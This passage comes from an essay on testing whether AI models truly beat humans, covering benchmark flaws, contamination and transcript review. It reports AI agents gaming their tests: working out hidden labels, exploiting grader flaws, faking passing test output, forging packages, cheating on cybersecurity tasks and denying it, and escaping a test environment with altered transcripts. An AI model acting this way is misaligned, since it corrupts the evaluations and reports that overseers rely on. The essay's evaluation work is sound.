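Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The formula peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at e times that distance, so a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained. A developer who watched only the proxy's score could miss the decline.

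Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between answers. The same formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features the models exploited.

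Developers cannot yet calculate a safe stopping point from these studies alone. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. The practical safeguard is to score checkpoints throughout training, using people or a grader that wasn't used to train the model, and to distrust any gain that appears only on the training reward.

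### Three checks on a suspicious metric

One check is to **score a trivial baseline**. For ratings, the baseline can give every item the average. For captions, it can use random captions or ones copied from similar images. For an AI grader, it can always choose the longer answer. If the baseline scores close to people, a good score takes little skill, but a low baseline score doesn't prove that the metric is sound. On COCO's development images, random captions had a CIDEr of 0.051 and copied ones 0.365, far below the human score of 0.854, yet CIDEr misranked people and systems.

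**A second metric should fail in a different way from the first.** Average error should be reported with a correlation and a comparison of the ratings' spread. In *GUIDE* (2025), for example, three language models' paper ratings had variances of 0.10 to 0.26, compared with 1.46 for human reviewers. Adding similar metrics helps little. In the COCO challenge, three other word-based metrics had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with CIDEr, so their agreement with it was weak confirmation.

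**Experts can give blind pairwise preferences.** They compare the model's work with a person's work on the same item, shown in random order and with the same formatting. As with a human baseline, the judges' expertise should suit the claim. Ferstler and colleagues' readers could say which English version they enjoyed more, but only people who also read the original language could check whether a version was faithful.

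Experts should judge correctness separately from overall quality. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. The AI reviewers raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewer of a paper, but their points were less often correct. GPT-5.2 still ranked above the top-rated human overall, which would mislead an editor who cares most about avoiding false criticisms.

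It also helps to ask judges which version they think the model produced. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, readers identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, but in 28 of 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human translation. Their guesses about authorship may have influenced their preferences, or the other way round.

Finally, the analysis has to allow for the same people making several judgments. Treating the 772 judgments as independent would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points around the 68 percent preference for human translation. Ferstler and colleagues allowed for differences between readers and books, and their 95 percent interval for the odds of preferring the human translation ran from 1.4 to 7.6.

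## Checking for leaked answers, shortcuts and tuning to the test

Even when the human baseline is fair, the labels are sound and the metric is sensible, a model can beat the baseline because it had help that the test's designers wanted to exclude. Its training data may contain test questions or answers, which is called *contamination*. An agent (a model that can run commands and browse files) can also find answers while it takes the test. A *shortcut* is a pattern that lets a model predict the scored answer without using the skill under test. Developers can also tune to the test by trying many versions of a system and keeping the one that scores highest, even if no version sees an answer.

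A score above the share of valid items is one of the clearest signs that a model benefited from leaked answers, shortcuts or tuning to the test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to reach such a score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited programming test.

### The implied ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the developers addressed it. The model edits the code, which must then pass a set of hidden tests. Some tests check the requested change, and others check that everything else still works. The tests come from the developers' own solution, the *reference fix*.

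When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the company dropped those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent).

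About 49 of these had *narrow* tests, which reject correct solutions because some detail differs from the reference fix. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. About 26 tasks had *wide* tests, which check for things the description leaves out. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three problems with one function together, and the tests cover all three even though the description mentions only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

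If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside information, the highest score possible without it is 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported an average of 93.9 percent over five runs.

That average means about 30 failures per run. Even if all of them were on flawed tasks, the model passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. If those passes included all 33 tasks with wide tests or miscellaneous flaws, the model still passed about 18 of the 49 with narrow tests, where it had to match a detail that the description doesn't give.

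### How a model could pass flawed tasks

The model may have learned the answers in training, since the projects and their histories are public. OpenAI first suspected this of its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model apparently remembered the release notes, which gave it the name even if it had never seen the fix.

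OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reproduced reference fixes or exact wording from the descriptions of some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. These examples prove that some of the material was in the training data, but OpenAI published them without saying how many tasks each model had memorized.

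In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece and had experts judge whether the model supplied details it had not yet seen. Every model they tested showed clear signs of memory on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18 percent. The 18 percent figure is the safer one, because a model can guess some details. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53 percent on tasks from elsewhere.

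Good guesses could also explain some of Mythos Preview's passes. A model that knows a project's conventions might choose the expected name, and a thorough one might fix the neighbouring bugs that a wide test checks. On a similar test, SWE-bench Pro, such guesses seem to fail often. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired, mostly by stating something the tests already required. Before the repairs, every system tested had failed the same 18 tasks. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. If Mythos Preview also guessed right on about a third of flawed tasks, it would pass about 27 of the 82, rather than the 51 it passed. This comparison probably understates how often guesses work, because Dan and colleagues found some of the faulty instructions by looking at tasks models had failed.

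The audit may also have counted some solvable tasks as flawed. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 attempts. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives a lower estimate of the flawed share. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and estimated from this that 5 to 10 percent of the whole test was flawed. That implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent, and Mythos Preview's score falls inside that range.

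Applying Brand and Denain's rate of 14 in 40 to OpenAI's 138 tasks would give 48 flawed tasks and a ceiling of about 90 percent. OpenAI's count deserves more weight as a measure of unfair tasks because it had more reviewers and a second team rechecked their findings. But an unfair task may still be solvable, so 83.6 percent is a bound only if every flawed task is impossible without inside information. That is especially doubtful for tasks with wide tests. The score most likely reflects a mix of memory, good guesses and an overly strict count, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

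### Anthropic's memorisation filter

Anthropic looked for memorised fixes in its own results. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory. The estimate was higher when the solution repeated distinctive comments, or copied code that a programmer could have written in other ways. Anthropic told the model to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A separate rule flagged long stretches of identical comments.

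Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any of the compared models scored above a threshold, and recalculated the results. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least 9.6 points of its 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, though it acknowledged signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

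This result concerns Mythos Preview's lead over an older model and does not explain how it passed so many flawed tasks. That depends on which tasks the filter removed. The filter removed 8 to 15 percent of SWE-bench Verified, or 40 to 75 tasks. If it removed 75 tasks and all of them were flawed, 7 flawed tasks would remain among 425, and the ceiling would be 98.4 percent. A score of 94 percent on those tasks would be unremarkable. If it removed 40 tasks and none was flawed, the ceiling would be 82.2 percent, and the score would be as hard to explain as before.

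The filter may also miss the kind of memory that matters most here. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the code itself, and its solution may look little like the reference fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer programming test, made a similar comparison and found no sign of word-for-word copying, though its paper notes that this doesn't rule out contamination.

### A critic's simulation

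In *anthropic-error*, GitHub user kmdupr33 posted a simulation that produces a graph like Anthropic's even though memorisation explains the whole lead. Simulated Opus 4.6 passes about 80 percent of 500 tasks. Simulated Mythos Preview passes the same tasks and about half of those that Opus 4.6 failed. These extra passes represent memorised tasks and receive higher memorisation scores, but the lead still stays at about 9 or 10 points for almost any threshold on those scores.

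However, Anthropic removed flagged tasks from every model's results, whereas the simulation removes a task only from the results of the model whose own memorisation score is too high. A hard task that Mythos Preview memorised therefore disappears from Mythos Preview's results but still counts as a failure for Opus 4.6. The table shows the lead expected under each rule, given the simulation's assumptions.

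| Threshold | Lead with the simulation's rule | Lead with Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (all tasks) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.2 | 8.9 points | 0.2 points |

With Anthropic's rule, the simulated lead falls by more than half at a threshold of 0.7 and almost disappears at 0.2. The real lead fell by about a quarter at most at 0.7, and Anthropic reports that it stayed substantial at every threshold. The simulation as written therefore does not undermine Anthropic's analysis.

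The critic's general point still holds for a worse detector. If memorised and honest solutions received similar scores, the filter would remove tasks roughly at random and the lead would hardly change, however much of it came from memory. By Anthropic's figures, the full lead on SWE-bench Verified is about 65 tasks. Filtering at 0.7 leaves a lead of 9.6 points on 425 to 460 tasks, which is 41 to 44 tasks. If memory explained the entire lead, the detector must therefore have missed more than 60 percent of it. Missing that much seems unlikely for copied code but quite possible for remembered names and requirements.

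### What would settle the question

Anthropic could measure its detector's miss rate by training a model on known reference fixes, having it solve the corresponding tasks, and counting how many solutions the detector fails to flag. It could also publish Mythos Preview's results on the 82 flawed tasks, showing which ones the filter removed.

The most direct test is to change the unstated details. In the pylint task, evaluators could replace `get_annotation` in the hidden tests with another name that engineers consider equally natural, still without mentioning it in the description. A model that guesses from the project's conventions should do about equally well with either name, but a model that remembers the original fix should do much better with the original name. For wide tests, evaluators could replace the extra bugs with new ones of similar difficulty. They would need to change most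 of the 82 tasks, since a few names could favour one explanation by chance.

Some faulty tasks can expose leaks without being modified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The model has to add an operator that checks whether a value is missing from a list, but the tests expect "false" when the value is missing. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another task, where the instructions ask for one space but the tests require two. A model that follows the instructions will fail, so a pass is a reason to look for a leak.

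### Later audits of SWE-bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, yet the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

The implied ceiling is above 70 percent because some broken tasks have tests that check so little that incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI's human reviewers marked 34.1 percent of the tasks as broken, including 9.4 percent whose main problem was weak tests. Its automated reviewers, supervised by a researcher, gave figures of 27.4 and 4.1 percent. Subtracting the tasks with weak tests leaves 23 to 25 percent that could reject correct work, which puts the ceiling at 75 to 77 percent, still a few points below the best score.

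Dan and colleagues found one way a model could get such a score. A leading model had copied reference fixes word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6 percent of the test, far more than the excess over the ceiling, although this may not be the model that scored 80.3 percent.

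Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many only because of faults in how the grading ran. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution, which had to pass the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, and each task was solved by at least one system, so the ceiling on this version is close to 100 percent. However, the fixes are still public, so a model could have memorized them during training even if it has no internet access during the test.

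If the tests are weak, a wrong solution can pass even without leaked answers or shortcuts. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8 percent of the passing solutions were wrong. Such passes inflate a score, though tests that reject correct solutions can also make it too low.

### Automated researchers that tuned to their test

A team can overfit to a test without any contamination if it keeps using the scores to decide what to try next. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. The agents' goal was to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 when a student matches the strong ceiling. They wrote and ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and could submit predictions as often as they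 liked to a server that returned a PGR.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chatbot replies and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On programming questions, they learned to recognise which model had written a solution and how often that model was correct, or ran the code to see whether it worked. They used the returned scores to work out some of the hidden test labels. They also trained the same method with many random seeds (starting points for training), kept the model with the luckiest result, and used it to train the next one. None of the researchers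 had predicted these tricks.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. Disqualifying them protects the result from the most obvious shortcuts, but not from the effects of choosing ideas by their scores on one test for hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data that developers use to choose between versions.

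They therefore applied two of the agents' methods to other data, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves.

| Where the researchers tried the methods | Best method | Another leading method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Programming | PGR of 0.47 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method's PGR on programming was about half its PGR on chatbot replies, but still double the human-tuned result. This is good evidence that the agents found something useful, but weaker evidence that their method nearly closes the gap in general.

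The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had reached a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would perform on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they didn't try richer ways of scoring its answers.

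### Why the best of many runs overstates skill

The best score among many submissions is partly due to luck, as is the top score in a human baseline. If the scores of equally good methods vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best score will on average exceed their true accuracy by the amounts in the table. The last column converts this excess to PGR for a 10-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

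| Number of submissions | Average excess of the best score | Excess in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.8 points | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 0.23 |

The excess grows quickly over the first submissions and then slowly. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of it, so a moderate limit helps little. Wen and colleagues found something similar for the agents' tricks in general, where limits helped only when they were very tight, at about 10 submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same tricks returned.

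Methods usually do differ in quality, and then the best score reflects both skill and luck. If true quality and luck both follow normal distributions, a reasonable estimate of the winner's true quality is

estimate = average score + (variance of true quality / variance of scores) × (winner's score − average score)

Suppose a team's submissions have an average PGR of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and repeated runs show that luck alone has a standard deviation of 0.10. Luck then accounts for 0.01 of the 0.04 variance in scores, so the fraction not due to luck is 0.75. A winner with a PGR of 0.97 would have an estimated true PGR of about 0.85 (0.50 + 0.75 × 0.47). These figures are invented, but they suggest that luck of this size could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, though it could easily explain the last few hundredths, which would decide whether a method appears to reach or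 exceed the ceiling.

The formula assumes that luck is independent of the search. When agents build each new model from the luckiest earlier one, information about the test accumulates in the models. No simple correction removes it, so evaluators need new data that was not used in the search.

### Speed-ups that the hardware rules out

Physical limits can show that a score is wrong before anyone finds the cause. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for graphics processors, had made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Programmers outside the company soon found that some of the results were false. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

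A GPU can only move data and do arithmetic so fast, which sets a minimum running time:

time ≥ the larger of (data moved / memory speed) and (calculations needed / calculation speed)

Suppose an operation must move 6 gigabytes of data on a GPU that can move 3 terabytes per second. It needs at least 2 milliseconds. If the standard code takes 3 milliseconds, no replacement that does the same work can be more than 1.5 times faster, so a measured speed-up of 100 times must be an error or a trick. If the standard code takes 50 milliseconds, a speed-up of up to 25 times is possible.

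Code can legitimately beat the calculated limit if the data is already in the chip's small, fast memory, or if some of the work is unnecessary, for example because half the numbers are zero. Evaluators should rule out both explanations before they accuse a system of cheating.

Most programming tests have no physical limit to expose a false score, so the grading has to be secure. Dan and colleagues got full marks from the original SWE-bench Pro grader with a script that left the project's code untouched and replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Their new version of the grader copies only the agent's code changes into a clean environment and runs the tests there. The new version also caught several agents that had forged missing software packages. Forgeries inside the code changes can still get through, so the team checks for those separately.

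### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages each model's results over 25 scenarios and keeps the test items private. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios use 11 environments and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

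| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so its choice of scenarios could explain the difference between cheating rates of 4 and 8 percent, but not between 1 and 60 percent. The rates also don't show how much cheating raised any particular score. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9 percent of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks under conditions designed to block cheating. It did try to cheat, in one run by disguising a request for outside software as permitted traffic, which the system refused. A high cheating rate is a reason to examine a model's scores more closely, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

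### Fresh items

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which answers can reach a model. Keeping a test private helps, but it prevents only the most obvious one.

| How the answer reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test item is in the training data | A public question and its answer | Keep the items private |
| The item's source is in the training data | A private medical test based on published cases | Check where items come from |
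| The outcome is in the training data | A "prediction" of something that has since happened | Use events after training ended |
| The pattern is in the training data | A new word problem that follows a familiar template | Alter the items |
| The model finds the answer during the test | The fix is in the project's files or online | Isolate the test and review transcripts |

Items written after a model's training ended guard against more of these routes than private items do. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data cutoff, and the model scored 97.6 percent on it, compared with 42.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at mathematical proofs, but little evidence about how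 either model passed flawed programming tasks.

A lower score on new items doesn't prove contamination, because they may be harder. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3 percent of a set of tasks created after its release. To interpret such a gap, evaluators need to know how hard each set is for people, or for a model that could not have seen either.

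### Altered items

Altering existing items avoids that problem if the changes don't affect difficulty. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some passages, without changing what the programs did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, they applied it to 110 of the newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3 percent. This control is weaker than it looks because the model solved only 19 of those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified it had lost about a quarter of its successes. The same loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Familiarity with a well-known project is also a legitimate advantage for engineers, so some of the fall on SWE-bench Verified may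 reflect the loss of useful knowledge instead of memorised answers.

Anthropic altered 100 questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv test after finding that most of the test's questions and answers were in the training data. For example, a question about the second-highest line became one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memory of the original answers probably contributed little to their scores. Anthropic could not make comparable changes to another contaminated test, MMMU-Pro, and left its score out of the report.

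Evaluators can also remove information that a model should need. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, without web access or extended reasoning. The model still answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly. Some of the longer answers showed real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1 percent accuracy among short answers a better upper estimate of memorisation.

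A related method is to check whether scores rise when questions are damaged. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had models delete and garble parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, then combined several damaged versions and asked for an answer. Several models did better than with the full question, which Song and colleagues attribute to contamination. But several rewritings could also help a model by, for example, restating the problem more clearly, so this result is only a reason to investigate further.

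### Limited submissions

Developers need feedback while they work, so the practical solution is to use two test sets, one they can submit to freely and one they use only once, after choosing a final version. The final test should contain different items and come from a different source. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on the harder questions reserved for a second test, because those questions shared those patterns.

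Reports should state how many versions the developers tried and how they chose the winner. Developers who cannot get new data can at least retrain the winning method with several new random seeds and report the average. This removes the advantage of a lucky original seed, but the method may still have won partly because it happened to suit those test items.

### Transcript review

An agent's transcript records the commands it ran, the files it opened and the pages it visited, so it can show that the agent found an answer during the test instead of working it out. The score alone can't show this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to search transcripts for cheating, and has people confirm what its automated tool finds.

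Cheating can have a large effect on scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reviews 1,518 transcripts from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the test system. The strictest warning against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

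Evaluators need to read the transcript even if they also ask the model whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Transcript review can also fail. NIST warns that its tool may miss some cases, and Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of their test environment and investigators later found altered transcripts. Evaluators therefore also need a separate record of network traffic and file access that the agent cannot change.

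When evaluators find a copied answer, they should block its source and run the task again. In Dan and colleagues' audit, counting every copied pass as a failure would have removed 351 passes from the model's score, but the model still got 237 of them without access to GitHub.

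## Testing whether the skill is real

Once evaluators have found no faults in the baseline, labels, metric or test, real skill becomes the most likely explanation for a high score. They can also test for it directly. The strongest tests use an *independent criterion*, a check on correctness that does not rely on the judgment the model is said to surpass.

### Game results, proofs and outcomes

The rules of a game decide who won, so even a weak player can tell that a program has beaten a strong player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, a Go-playing program, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. If the games were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate against those players would run from 83 to 100 percent. A later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo. These results show who plays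 better over a whole game, but not whether any particular move was good.

Computer-checked proofs are at least as firm. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists Alpöge's 2026 Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the recent achievements of language models. The hypothesis bears on how prime numbers are distributed, and its original version was posed in 1859. Checking the proof requires no human labels or baseline. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, because the program would also accept a valid proof of something else. One proof also doesn't show how often the same system would solve other problems, or how much people helped.

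Outcomes in medicine and law take longer to arrive, and decisions can prevent anyone from observing them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that when a suspect is in jail, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. Similarly, doctors seldom biopsy a skin lesion that looks harmless, so a study of biopsied lesions provides little evidence about the cancers that everyone missed.

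### Predicting sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. One network predicted the patient's sex. It was tested on two groups of new patients, one of 12,026 and one of 999. In both groups, given one photograph from a random man and one from a random woman, it would tell which was which about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Eye doctors had no established method for telling a patient's sex from such photographs, and researchers had not thought that the photographs contained this information.

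The network learned from labels in patients' records, not from doctors, so the result isn't puzzling. If doctors had guessed the labels, the network would have learned nothing from them, and the noise ceiling would have been 50 percent. If the records give the wrong sex for 1 percent of patients, the noise ceiling is 99 percent. The network's score therefore depends on what the photographs contain, not on how much doctors can see in them. Copying a doctor's misconception can't have raised the score either, because the labels don't reflect any doctor's judgment.

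Labels based on facts don't rule out shortcuts. If one clinic saw mostly women and used an unusual camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognising the camera. Both groups of new patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, so testing on them might not expose such a shortcut. Poplin and colleagues made maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. Eye doctors who did not know what the network was predicting reviewed 100 images and found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This suggests the signal is anatomical, but the maps came from a separate, smaller network. Testing on photographs from new clinics with different cameras would be better.

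Doctors can learn a patient's sex without a photograph, so the practical value lies in the study's other predictions. For major cardiovascular events in the next five years, the network's area under the ROC curve was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. The test group had only 150 such events, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. This comparison is trustworthy because it uses an independent criterion, and it gives no sign that the network is better than the calculator.

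### Whether experts can improve the model's answer

Many tasks have no single correct answer to check against. If a patient asks a chatbot about a rash, several replies could be good. For such tasks, evaluators can give experts the model's answer and ask them to improve it. If the experts often succeed, they know something the model missed, even if the model's answers score higher than those the experts write from scratch.

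OpenAI tried this with HealthBench, a test it built in 2025 with 262 doctors from 60 countries. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for what a reply should include or avoid. GPT-4.1 grades replies against these criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who wrote replies without help scored lowest. Doctors who edited replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring those from physicians.

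The September models had therefore beaten unaided doctors while still making mistakes or omissions that doctors could fix. The unaided doctors probably scored lower partly because of the format. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, and a doctor who gives sound advice in two sentences can miss many criteria that a longer reply would meet.

GPT-4.1 also graded the replies, including its own. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check of the grader, comparing its decisions on 3,000 sampled items with 6,200 grades from physicians. The grader's F-measures for "met" and "not met" averaged 0.707, almost exactly the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. Doctors agree with each other about as well, but this level of agreement still leaves many criteria in dispute, and the check doesn't show whether the grader favours its own replies.

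A newer comparison, HealthBench Professional, dates from April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, with an adjustment for the length of the reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff | 59.0 |
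| GPT-5.4 on its own | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

OpenAI deliberately included extra hard conversations, and about a third of the cases came from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses. This selection should lower models' scores more than physicians', so it is unlikely to explain the models' lead. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the product. GPT-5.4 is 15.3 points ahead in the clinicians' version and 4.4 points ahead on its own. The physicians wrote their own answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether they could have improved the model's.

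Much of what experts change when they edit an answer is evidently a matter of preference rather than correction. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), using one clinician's reply to a patient as the draft for another clinician reduced the second clinician's editing by only 24 percent.

A fair test needs other experts to compare each original answer with its edited version, without knowing which is which. Suppose they prefer the edited version of 30 answers and the original of 28, and see no difference in the other 42. The average gain is close to zero, but the 30 improvements might include corrections of several dangerous errors. Evaluators should therefore count corrections and new mistakes separately. They should also have experts edit one another's answers in the same way, to measure how often a second expert's edits improve an answer.

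### When experts change their minds

An expert who rejects a model's answer may accept it after reading the model's reasons, either because they point out something the expert missed or just because they are well written.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) shows how convincing such writing can be. Five internal-medicine physicians read two discussions of each of 31 difficult cases, one by an AI system called CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 judgments. Guessing would have given about 31, so they must have noticed real differences between the texts and drawn the wrong conclusion. On a subset of 22 cases, they also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. These ratings show that the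 physicians found the discussions persuasive, but whether the discussions were correct has to be checked against the confirmed diagnoses.

To separate correction from persuasion, evaluators need some cases with known answers. Experts answer, read the model's reasons, and answer again. Suppose an expert and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 60 of them. The table shows two ways the expert could change their mind on 64 of the 100 questions.

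| | Reasons that inform | Reasons that only persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Expert switches when the model is right (60 questions) | 48 | 38 |
| Expert switches when the model is wrong (40 questions) | 16 | 26 |
| Questions the expert gets right before | 40 | 40 |
| Questions the expert gets right after | 72 | 52 |

In the first column, the expert uses the reasons to tell good answers from bad ones and ends up more accurate than the model on these questions. In the second, the expert switches to the model's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong. The expert's accuracy still rises, but only because the model was right more often to begin with. Accepting all the model's answers would have given an accuracy of 60.

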